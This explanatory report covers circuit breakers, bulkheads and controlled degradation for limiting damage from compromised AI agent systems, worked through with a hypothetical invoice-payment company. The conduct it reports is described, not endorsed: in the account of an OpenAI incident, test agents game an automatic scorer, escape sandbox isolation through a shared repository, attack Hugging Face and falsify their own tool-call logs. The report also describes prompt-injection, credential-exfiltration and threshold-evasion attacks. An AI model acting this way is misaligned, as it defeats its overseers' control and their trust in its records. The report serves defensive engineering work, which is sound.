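# Circuit breakers and controlled degradation for limiting the damage from a compromised AI agent system

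## What do blast radius, circuit breaking and controlled degradation mean?

Circuit breakers and controlled degradation are methods for limiting the damage after an attacker has compromised part of an AI agent system. A circuit breaker automatically cuts off the part of the system that has gone wrong. Controlled degradation keeps the rest running with reduced powers while people investigate. Engineers who run large websites use both, mostly against accidents such as an overloaded database or a failed data centre. Intruders are harder to handle because they can look for whatever the circuit breaker left open, and the access controls that protected the full system may not work in the reduced one. Engineers can check those controls with deterministic tests, which use fixed inputs, faults and steps so that the result does not depend on what a model generates.

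### Agent systems and how attackers get in

An agent system is one or more AI models together with the software, tools, credentials, memory and message channels they use to act. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which on its own only produces text. The surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a database entry, and returns the results so the model can choose the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, notes that these systems run without continuous human intervention and that some agents create other agents for sub-tasks.

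A hypothetical company uses four agents to handle supplier invoices. A Reader agent opens suppliers' emails. A Planner agent decides what needs doing and assigns the work. A Records agent can edit the company's 40,000 supplier records, including bank details. A Payments agent can make 20 payments a minute of up to 5,000 euros each, or at most 100,000 euros a minute.

A supplier email can contain hidden text that the Reader's model treats as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A thief with a copy of the Payments agent's access key can send requests under that agent's identity without interacting with the model. Someone who tampers with an outside tool, such as a currency converter that the Records agent calls, can insert instructions into the tool's output. Any of these attacks can result in a compromised agent, meaning one whose actions an attacker can wholly or partly control.

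The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario. An organisation lets an agent approve procurement, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agencies present this as an illustration, not a reported incident.

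### Assume breach

Keeping attackers out is still worthwhile, but nobody can guarantee that it will work against prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep data strictly separate from commands. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or from a stranger's email. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection, and he advises them to reduce its impact.

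He estimates that the worst-case impact is the damage the attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the Payments agent, that is 100,000 euros a minute. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the LLM. He also passes on a rule from a public exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. Since anyone can email the Reader, it should have no privileged tools.

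Security engineers use the term "assume breach" for planning as if prevention has already failed. It is one of the principles of zero trust, an approach in which no user, device or program is trusted just because it is inside the network. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) asks defenders to work "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". In practice, this means denying access by default and continuously logging and inspecting activity inside the environment.

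In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) apply the assumption to the model itself. They examined 12 open-source security-testing agent systems, and in 10 of them an attacker who began inside the agent's working environment could take over the operator's machine. Sandboxes, which are meant to confine a program, did not prevent this in most of the tools that had one. Their proposed architecture assumes that the LLM "will behave arbitrarily and maliciously" and limits what it can reach. The sample is narrow, since security-testing agents have unusually dangerous tools, but the premise applies equally to the Payments agent.

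### The joint agency guidance

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand applied similar thinking to AI agents. NSA (2026) announced their guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued its own notice on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature, and should plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

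O'Reilly's *Design for Resilience*, a chapter of the handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, defines resilience as a system's ability to hold out against a major malfunction or disruption. The agencies ask for agents that keep working in part when some functions fail. For reversibility, they want operators to keep earlier versions of an agent for restoring known good behaviour, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. However, O'Reilly's *Design for Recovery*, from the same handbook, points out that undoing an unstable release can bring back an old security hole. For containment, the agencies say operators should put high-risk agents in separate domains, deny agents write access to logs, and set up rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

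This is advice from officials, not an experimental result. Most of the recommendations are one line long and give no thresholds. Two of them can also conflict, because agents should stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer but also keep partly working when something breaks. If the company's fraud check goes down at midnight, the Payments agent would stop under the first recommendation but might keep going under the second. Someone has to decide beforehand which recommendation applies to each action.

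The agencies would have a more basic objection to the invoice company. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out an agent that can send 100,000 euros a minute. They also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is a strong reason to put the decisive controls in ordinary code, which engineers can test without predicting a model's output.

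### Blast radius

Reliability engineers use "blast radius" to mean how far the effects of a fault reach. The content-delivery company Fastly, for example, describes isolating faults so that each one affects as little as possible and other services keep running. This report uses the wider security meaning, which is everything an attacker can read, change or stop as a result of one compromise before defenders contain it.

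Under that definition, blast radius depends on both permissions and time. At the Payments agent's full rate, an attacker can move 300,000 euros in three minutes and 4.5 million in 45 minutes, if the account holds that much. Through the Records agent, an attacker can corrupt at most 40,000 records, however long the attack lasts. The company can restore altered records from a backup, but a payment may be gone for good, and a backup can't undo the theft of bank details. A single figure in euros would miss much of this harm, so an estimate of blast radius needs to list the actions an attacker could take as well as their possible cost.

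### Circuit breakers and enforcement points

A circuit breaker is a control outside the model that automatically blocks a class of actions once a stated condition is met. When it starts blocking, it is said to trip. For example, the company might set a breaker to trip on the sixth request within ten minutes to pay bank accounts that changed the same day. All payments would then stop, but the Reader could still open emails. The term comes from electrical wiring by way of software engineering, where a breaker usually stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing.

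A circuit breaker must sit outside the model, because a rule such as "stop if the payments look odd" in the Payments agent's instructions leaves the decision to the component that the attacker may be steering. The automatic restriction of permissions in the joint guidance is much the same as a circuit breaker, though the guidance does not use that term.

A circuit breaker blocks actions at an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that an action must pass through and that can refuse it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes whether to allow access, from a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision when a request comes in. In the invoice company, the enforcement point would be a payment gateway between the Payments agent and the bank. The gateway can block only the requests that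 pass through it, so if the agent holds a key that also works directly at the bank, money can still leave after the breaker trips.

### Fail open and fail closed

If one part of a system decides whether to allow an action and another part enforces the decision, the deciding part can be down when a request arrives. A system that fails closed then refuses the action, while one that fails open allows it. Both differ from a breaker tripping, which happens when the system has observed something its rules forbid.

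Suppose the gateway asks a fraud-checking service about every payment, and the service stops responding. If the gateway fails closed, suppliers are paid late, whereas failing open lets through up to 100,000 euros a minute unchecked and gives an attacker a reason to knock out the fraud check first. The choice looks easy for payments, but it is harder where a refusal could hurt someone, as with a door that must unlock in a fire. A chapter on reliability from the technical publisher Manning therefore distinguishes "fail-safe", which puts safety first, from "fail-closed", which puts security first, and the two can call for opposite behaviour. In the joint agency guidance, a fail-safe agent stops and asks a human.

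### Controlled degradation

Controlled degradation is a planned move to a smaller set of functions and permissions while part of the system has failed, is cut off or is no longer trusted. A degraded mode is a named state of reduced service with its own list of permitted actions. The company could define a mode called "payments held". In that mode, the Reader still files incoming invoices, the Planner queues them, the Records agent can read supplier records but not change them, and the gateway blocks every payment.

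Controlled degradation differs from an unplanned failure because engineers decide in advance which functions will remain and write them down. After an unplanned failure, the remaining functions are whichever ones happened to survive, and a hurried workaround may give an agent more access than it had before. With a written list, engineers can check whether the enforcement point correctly allows or refuses each action by each agent. Reducing the number of functions does not necessarily make the system safer. If the "payments held" mode let staff release urgent payments by email without the usual second approval, the company would have fewer functions but weaker control over the most dangerous one.

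### Two things that resemble a circuit breaker

A kill switch stops everything, and a person usually has to trigger it. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions mechanisms to "interrupt or halt agent operations where necessary", which covers both kill switches and narrower controls. At the invoice company, nobody will press the kill switch until someone notices the trouble, and each minute of delay can cost 100,000 euros at the Payments agent's full rate. The switch also halts the harmless filing of invoices, so staff may hesitate to press it on suspicion alone. A breaker trips automatically and can act on weaker evidence because it stops less. A company still needs a kill switch for cases that no breaker's condition covers.

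The other source of confusion is a training method with the same name. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models on two sets of examples. On the harmful set, training pushed each model's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) away from those of the original model, which breaks off the harmful answer. On the harmless set, training kept the representations close to the original to preserve ordinary performance. Over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, one model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

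A month later, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified version of one of those attacks succeeded every time. The attack directly alters the numerical form of the model's input, which a stranger who can only send emails cannot do. Zou and colleagues had called such access an unrealistically strong assumption. A circuit breaker at the payment gateway does not depend on how often a trained model resists attacks, because once the breaker has tripped, the gateway refuses the payment whatever the model produces. A company could well use both kinds, but from here on "circuit breaker" means only the control outside the model.

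### Attackers, and agents that overstep on their own

An agent can do damage without an attacker's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. They list such behaviour separately from malicious exploitation, and the causes do differ. The Payments agent might pay one invoice twice because it was instructed to clear a backlog, or pay a false invoice because an attacker planted it.

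At the gateway, though, both arrive as a payment request from the Payments agent, with valid credentials and a plausible amount. The gateway has no information about motive, and investigators may need hours to establish it, while payments can go through in the meantime. Containment therefore responds to the action before the cause is known.

Pasquini and colleagues further support this by treating an attacker as the worst case of agent misbehaviour, because an attacker deliberately tries to cause the unsafe actions that a planning error could cause by accident. They argue that a system that limits the damage from attacks is therefore robust against such errors "by construction". That holds for limits on the action itself, such as a cap on payments, but not for every defence against attackers. For example, a filter that looks for hidden instructions in email does not help when an agent misreads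 a genuine invoice. It is even less safe to assume that a limit that catches accidents will also catch attacks, since an attacker may learn where the limit is and stay just below it.

The cause matters again once the payments have stopped, because it determines whether the company needs to replace a stolen key or rewrite a badly worded instruction. If the company mistakes a theft for a badly worded instruction and switches the Payments agent back on without replacing the key, the thief can still use it.

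## How does damage spread from one compromised agent?

An attacker who compromises the Reader agent can use it to open emails and do little else. The damage grows when other agents act on what the Reader passes to them. This is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one component causes faults in the components that depend on it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

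*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), a September draft of that entry, describes a single error that passes from agent to agent until it harms the whole system. The error may start as a malicious input, a corrupted tool, a poisoned memory or an ordinary model mistake. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson on the same item from the security company Snyk, treats the way a defect spreads, whatever its origin, as the defining feature. SC Media, a trade publication that covered the published list, mentions rapid spread and spread between separate customers of one service as symptoms. The draft and the lesson use invented scenarios, which can explain how a cascade might happen but not how often one does.

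In the invoice company, an attacker could use five routes.

### Delegated tasks

The Planner decides which invoices to pay, and the Payments agent pays them. If the Payments agent treats an instruction from the Planner as proof that someone approved the payment, an attacker who steers the Planner doesn't need to compromise the Payments agent. Henderson and Nagpal give the example of a planner that wrongly concludes that the finance department approved mass refunds, which leads another agent to process thousands of them.

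In Snyk's scenario, four agents manage a company's servers. A planning agent receives usage figures in the wrong unit, so services running at 30% to 80% of capacity appear to be running at 3% to 8%. It proposes cutting capacity. An automatic policy approves the plan as low-risk, a deployment agent carries it out, and a security agent finds no rule against it. Customers' applications start failing hours later. Snyk blames treating delegation as authorisation. The planning agent had the authority to propose a change, and the deployment agent treated that authority as evidence that the change was correct.

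Nobody attacks the system in this scenario, but an attacker who falsified the same figures would get the same result without instructing any agent.

### Shared memory

Many agent systems keep notes that agents read during later tasks. Suppose the Planner reads a false invoice in an email and writes in shared memory that a supplier has changed banks and that the change needs no further confirmation. The Records agent may act on that note a week later, after the company has deleted the email.

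Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, survey threats to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously and keep long-term memories. They explain that an agent can retrieve poisoned content repeatedly, at several stages of its work, long after the original source has disappeared. OpenClaw users can also install skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills contained at least one vulnerability, though this figure doesn't measure how often attackers successfully exploit them.

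Memory also makes damage harder to undo. In Snyk's scenario, operators can restore the lost servers, but the planning agent's memory still records cutting them as a success, so the agent would propose the same cuts again. Henderson and Nagpal add that agents may have saved partial plans based on the bad data. Defenders therefore have to clean the memory before they restore normal operation.

### Shared credentials

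Agents that share a key have the same permissions, whatever their assigned roles. If the Reader and the Payments agent both used one company account, an attacker who controlled the Reader could bypass the Planner and make payments directly. Investigators could not tell from the bank's log which agent had made the payment.

Henderson and Nagpal imagine a security team whose agents share a service account, which an attacker uses to move from one agent to the next. The detection agent starts to dismiss genuine alerts, the response agent switches off protections and deletes logs that hold evidence of the attack, and the compliance agent reports false figures.

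### Messages between agents

Agents delegate tasks through a channel designed for giving orders, but an LLM can also treat a message meant only as information as an instruction. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents forward, summarise and store each other's messages, so one local failure can reach the whole system. It cites a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari, which demonstrated that a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others, and work on messages that spread through a group of agents and block useful coordination. An attacker can therefore use messages between agents to stop a system as well as to steer it.

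If the Reader at the invoice company summarizes a supplier's email and keeps the hidden instruction, the Planner receives that instruction from an internal agent rather than from an outside email. A rule against trusting outside text won't apply to it unless the system records where each piece of information came from.

### Automatic retries

Software often retries failed requests, and when several layers do this independently, the retries multiply. The blog post *The Cascade Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an agent with three such layers: the network connection code, the wrapper around each tool, and the agent's main loop. If each layer makes three attempts, one failure leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each layer retries three times after its first attempt, the total is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

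Retries are most dangerous when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. Suppose a bank makes a company's payment of 5,000 euros, but its reply never arrives. If the system keeps repeating the request, the company could pay 135,000 euros after 27 calls, or 320,000 after 64. An attacker who can only disrupt the bank's replies can therefore turn one legitimate payment into dozens. Engineers can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique number attached to the payment that lets the bank recognise and ignore repeats.

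### Mapping the routes as a graph

Engineers can map all these routes by drawing the system as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is an agent, a data store, a credential or an outside account. An arrow from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first can influence the second. If the map is complete, the blast radius includes at most the compromised node and every node reachable from it by following arrows.

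In the simplest version of the invoice company, the Reader sends messages to the Planner, which assigns tasks to the Records agent and the Payments agent. The Records agent edits the supplier records. The Payments agent looks up bank details in those records and draws on the company's bank account.

| Attacker starts at | Other nodes within reach |
|---|---|
| Reader | Planner, Records agent, supplier records, Payments agent, bank account |
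| Planner | Records agent, supplier records, Payments agent, bank account |
| Records agent | Supplier records, Payments agent, bank account |
| Payments agent | Bank account |

The Reader has the fewest permissions of the four agents, but damage from it can spread the furthest because the other three depend on it. A review that looked at each agent's permissions separately would probably rank it as the least dangerous.

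The arrow from the supplier records to the Payments agent is also easy to miss. An attacker who changes a supplier's bank details can divert genuine payments even if the Payments agent works perfectly. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that repairing single agents cannot resolve cascading failures.

Small design changes can alter which agents an attacker can reach. Jing and colleagues conclude from the studies they review that network structure, routing rules and memory sharing determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. If the company gave all four agents a common memory that each could read and write, an attacker could get from any agent to any other, and every row of the table would include the whole system.

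### Estimating how likely a path is

Engineers can also give each arrow a probability. Suppose an attacker who controls the Reader has a 0.5 chance of steering the Planner, and one who controls the Planner has a 0.4 chance of getting the Payments agent to make a false payment. If the two steps are independent, the whole path has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

That figure leaves out the path through the supplier records. Suppose an attacker who controls the Planner also has a 0.25 chance of diverting a payment by having the Records agent change a supplier's bank details. Both paths fail with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so at least one works with probability 0.55. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of reaching the Planner, so the overall chance of stealing money is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Adding the two paths' overall probabilities would give 0.325, which is too high because it double-counts the cases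 where both paths work.

An adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to what happens, breaks the assumption that agents fail independently. Suppose that, of 100 malicious test messages, 50 fool the Planner and 40 fool the Payments agent. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, about 20 messages would fool both. But the agents may share weaknesses because they run on the same model, and then as many as 40 messages could fool both. An attacker who can practise on a copy of that model will look for one of those messages and send only that one. The chance of success is then close to 1, even though the agents haven't changed.

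An attacker can also keep trying. Even if each attempt had an independent 0.2 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Such probabilities are still useful for analyzing accidents and for deciding which arrow to remove first. For the worst case, engineers should assume that an attacker will cross every arrow on the map.

### Counting reach, speed and reversibility separately

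The graph shows which nodes an attacker could eventually reach, but defenders also need to know how soon. They can label each arrow with a delay and add up the delays along the quickest path to each node. The blast radius after a given time is the set of nodes the attacker could have reached by then.

Suppose the company holds every new invoice for ten minutes before the Reader can pass it to the Planner. An attacker who arrives by email then needs at least ten minutes to reach the bank account. If defenders cut the link between the Reader and the Planner within that time, the damage stays with the Reader. The delay does not change which nodes are reachable, and it does not slow an attacker who already has the Payments agent's key.

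Fast damage can be easier to reverse than slow damage. An attacker might corrupt all 40,000 supplier records in a few minutes, and the company might restore them from a backup overnight if no one has used the false details. Another attacker might make one false payment of 5,000 euros a day. That is far below a limit of 20 payments a minute, but after 90 days the company has lost 450,000 euros and may never recover it. A combined risk score could rank either attack higher, depending on weights chosen in advance.

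Keeping the three measures separate also helps engineers choose a remedy. A circuit breaker can shorten an attack once it trips, but it cannot recover a stolen file. Requiring human approval before a payment prevents some irreversible harm, though it does little to stop an attacker from reading the supplier records.

### Bulkheads and separate credentials

A bulkhead is a fixed partition that keeps a failure in one part of a system from spreading to the others. The name comes from the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. A circuit breaker acts only after it detects a problem, but a bulkhead is in place from the start, so it sets an upper limit on the damage even when nobody detects the attack.

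A thief can take at most the money within reach or the payment rate multiplied by the time available, whichever is smaller. Suppose the company's bank account holds 1 million euros. A thief with the Payments agent's key can take 100,000 euros a minute and empty the account in ten minutes.

The company could replace that agent with four, each responsible for a quarter of the suppliers. Each would have its own key, its own account with 250,000 euros and a limit of 25,000 euros a minute.

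| Arrangement and starting point | Maximum loss after 3 minutes | Maximum loss after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One account, stolen payment key | €300,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Four accounts, one stolen payment key | €75,000 | €250,000 |
| Four accounts, compromised Planner | €300,000 | €1,000,000 |

Separate accounts cut the loss from one stolen key by three quarters. They make no difference if the attacker controls the Planner and all four payment agents obey it, because the attacker can then draw on every account. To limit that loss, the company would need to divide the Planner or have the payment gateway check each approval with a person or a separate finance system. A single key that worked for all four accounts would also remove this protection.

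Snyk recommends credentials that expire when a task ends, restricted access to tools, and separate networks. It adds that these controls stop a cascade from crossing a privilege boundary but not from spreading inside one, as the table illustrates. Jing and colleagues cautiously suggest, based on a young literature, that divided memories and separate privileges may last longer as defences than general prompt filters.

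A partition must also be outside the agents' control. In one of Henderson and Nagpal's scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in a financial news feed. A trading firm's market-analysis agent reads the feed and starts to pass on false reports about the market. The risk agent responds by raising the firm's trading limits, and other agents then make larger trades. The compliance monitor finds no violation because every trade is within the new limits. The invoice company would have the same weakness if its Planner could move money between the four accounts or raise their payment limits.

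Even when nobody attacks, bulkheads can make payments to suppliers late, because one account may run short while the other three have plenty of money. An automatic transfer from a common reserve would fix that, but it would also let a thief drain the reserve through a single account.

### A segmented design

Pasquini and colleagues propose a fuller set of partitions for the security-testing agents they studied. They divide the system into a worker, which runs the commands the model chooses, and an orchestrator, which runs the agent's main loop and holds the keys. The design treats the worker as malicious from the start because it deals with the outside world.

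The worker holds no secrets. When a tool needs a key, the orchestrator makes the call and returns the result. The two parts run in separate containers on separate networks and share no folders. They are connected only by two narrow channels, one for commands and their results and one for files. The orchestrator treats everything that comes back from the worker as potentially harmful. All the worker's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that blocks forbidden destinations. The worker cannot change the proxy's rules because the orchestrator stores them.

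A few security tools need special operating system privileges. Pasquini and colleagues place these tools in separate "privileged workers", where the model can set a few permitted options but cannot run its own code. An attacker who takes over the ordinary worker therefore does not gain those privileges.

The invoice company could similarly have its Reader open emails in a container without keys and return only a form containing a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. An attacker could still enter a false amount, but could no longer send the Planner a paragraph of instructions.

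Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge two remaining problems. If the proxy's rules are too loose, an attacker can still use the worker to cause some external harm. They also consider memory poisoning unsolved, because a person can approve rare events, such as installing a new skill, but not every note an agent writes. They advise sharing as little memory as possible between operations. The design is a proposal based on flaws in existing tools, and all four researchers work for Cracken, which sells security-testing software. Still, the design's central idea of giving the exposed component no secrets is sound on ordinary security grounds, since an attacker can't steal secrets from a component that never stored them.

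### The Hugging Face incident

A partition works only if no one has overlooked a connection across it. Henderson and Nagpal warn that agents can link up with new tools or with each other while a system is running, forming connections its designers never mapped. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to test them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can exploit known software vulnerabilities. It meant the agents to be fully isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway. The agents installed software from a shared package repository, which OpenAI had not set up to keep different users' activity separate, and they used it as a message board. About 700 later joined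 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes these agents as OpenAI's own models, which escaped its control during testing. No outside attacker steered them. Wijk and colleagues trace their behaviour to the agents' own reasoning. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. The incident is therefore evidence of how behaviour can spread between agents, but not of how easily an intruder could take them over.

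One agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July the total was more than 70,000 messages and files. When the attack began on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Those agents had already found the board, so the figure cannot be applied to agents in general, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part.

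Several of the routes described above appeared together:

- **Credentials:** One agent found a working Hugging Face credential exposed on the internet and posted it to the board.
- **Delegation:** A single coordinating agent sent around 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agent runs that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that led back to it.
- **Memory:** Resetting an agent's container would have returned that agent to an earlier state, but its messages would have stayed on the board for others to read.

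The agents could also alter the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the logged command differed from the one that actually ran. The falsified examples that investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. This supports the joint agencies' advice to deny agents write access to logs, and defenders should hesitate to judge the extent of a compromise from records that the affected agents could alter.

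Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and unedited reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them, and could redact non-public information. They report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI tools to sort the material and say those tools were often unreliable, so the smaller percentages are rough. The main finding, that supposedly isolated agents were in contact, doesn't depend on fine classification because the messages themselves prove it.

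If the invoice company's four agents all installed software from a similar shared repository, its map would need arrows between all of them, even where the organisation chart showed no connection. To remove those arrows, the company would have to give each agent its own repository, or use a shared one that agents could read but couldn't use to pass anything to each other.

Many agent runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The agents' activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July, two days after the attack began.

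## How does a circuit breaker work, and what changes when the fault is an attacker?

A circuit breaker makes cuts like Hugging Face's automatically, but software engineers designed it for a less serious problem, a service that has stopped working. Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his 2007 book *Release It!*, and O'Reilly's *Circuit breaking* quotes him describing breakers as a way to "automatically degrade functionality when the system is under stress".

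Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains how one unresponsive service can bring down the programs that depend on it. A program that calls another over a network may have to wait until a time limit expires. If many callers wait on the same unresponsive service, they run out of memory or connections and start to fail too. Fowler recommends wrapping the call in a small piece of code that counts failures. Once the count reaches a threshold, that code stops making the call and returns an error immediately. The caller loses one function but doesn't freeze, and the failing service receives fewer requests while it recovers.

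### Closed, open and half-open

The names of a breaker's states come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. A closed breaker lets requests through and an open one blocks them, whereas a system that "fails open" lets requests through when it fails. A half-open breaker lets a trial request through to check whether the service has recovered.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run agents, asks for an automatic cutoff on every external service an agent depends on. Its example settings trip the breaker when 50% of requests in a 60-second window fail, or after five timeouts in a row. The breaker then tries the service again every 30 seconds. With those numbers, a breaker works roughly like this:

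```
on each request:
    if state is OPEN and 30 seconds have passed:
        state = HALF-OPEN
    if state is OPEN, or a trial is already running:
        return an error immediately

    result = call the service

    if state is HALF-OPEN:
        if result is a success:
            state = CLOSED; clear the counts
        else:
            state = OPEN; restart the 30 seconds
    else:
        update the counts
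        if 50% of calls in the last 60 seconds failed,
           or the last 5 calls all timed out:
            state = OPEN; start the 30 seconds

    return result
```

Suppose the bank's payment service breaks down and rejects every request from the invoice company. The Payments agent sends one request every three seconds, so after about 30 seconds ten of the last 20 requests have failed and the breaker trips. If the service hangs instead, and each request times out at the gateway after five seconds, the breaker trips at the fifth timeout, 17 seconds after the first request. Once the breaker has tripped, the bank receives about 20 trial requests in a ten-minute outage instead of 200 ordinary ones.

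What a breaker counts matters even for ordinary faults. Fowler's simplest version trips after five failures, but any success resets the count to zero. A service that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once would never trip it, although 80% of calls fail. AWS's 50% rule would catch that service. However, a percentage is unreliable when there are few requests, since one failure after a quiet minute is a 100% error rate. A breaker that uses percentages therefore also needs a minimum number of requests, which AWS's example does not include.

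Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a more cautious recovery. The half-open breaker admits a limited number of requests and closes only after several successes in a row. The breaker can also lengthen its wait from a few seconds after the first trip to several minutes if the fault persists.

### A compromised agent can return successes

A thief who has the Payments agent's key starts sending 20 payments a minute to their own account. The bank accepts every one, so the error rate is 0%, nothing times out, and the breaker stays closed until the company's account is empty. In Fowler's simplest version, each accepted payment also resets the failure count.

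An ordinary circuit breaker measures whether a service works, but a compromised system may still work perfectly. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) warn in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that an attacker can fully compromise an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same problem with logs in *How we contain Claude across products*. Once a malicious tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

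Anthropic also describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt with a hidden purpose. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's filters had nothing unusual to detect. The exercise tested only one prompt, so the result is not a general success rate, but it is a clear case of an agent completing a harmful task without an error.

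Some intruders cause errors, for instance by trying actions that a stolen key doesn't permit, so a burst of refused requests is a useful warning. But a breaker that counts only errors will miss the requests that do the damage, because the system accepts them.

### An attacker can adapt

Unlike a broken database, an attacker may change their behaviour to avoid a threshold. The earlier rule trips on the sixth request within ten minutes to pay bank accounts that changed the same day. An attacker who learns this can send five payments of 5,000 euros every ten minutes, or 150,000 euros an hour. At that pace, they can empty a company account holding 1 million euros in about six and a half hours without tripping the breaker.

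Repeated attempts help an attacker against a real model, as they did in the earlier calculation. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the whole increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time. A breaker therefore has to work against an attacker who can send many requests and needs only one to succeed.

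Some attackers would rather trip the breaker than avoid it. A competitor who wants to disrupt the company could stop all its payments by arranging six suspicious requests. An ordinary fault can also trip a breaker unnecessarily, but an attacker can choose when to trip it.

### The dependency needs protection from the caller

*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the breakers that software companies use and found that programmers usually install them on the caller's side, often as a software library inside the calling program. That placement is sensible when the dependency is broken and the caller is healthy, because the caller saves time by obeying the breaker.

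At the invoice company, the bank is working normally, but the Payments agent may be working for a thief. The breaker must now protect the dependency (the bank) from the caller (the agent). A library inside the agent's own program can't do this, because an attacker who controls the program can remove the library, and a thief with a copy of the key can call the bank without running the program.

The contrast is not absolute, because Fowler lists relieving an overloaded server as one benefit of a breaker, and Meiklejohn and colleagues describe load shedding, in which the server itself refuses requests it can't handle, as a server-side form of circuit breaker. A security breaker is positioned more like load shedding but measures something different, since a server with plenty of spare capacity can still make a fraudulent payment.

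### What a security breaker needs

#### Conditions on actions and their effects

A security breaker has to examine what a request would do. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker (2026) gives the example of a rule that limits each order to one refund, which can't exceed the purchase price. A company with that rule can calculate its maximum loss on refunds without predicting what an attacker might write in a prompt. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, illustrates the design with AWS products, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

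A circuit breaker keeps a running total across requests and blocks the whole class of actions once the total gets too high. A rule that judges each request separately lacks this protection. The sample policy that Brooker prints allows refunds below 500, and a thousand refunds of 499 would all satisfy that line. The two kinds of check work best together, because a running total may react too late to a single large theft. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* likewise observes that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action.

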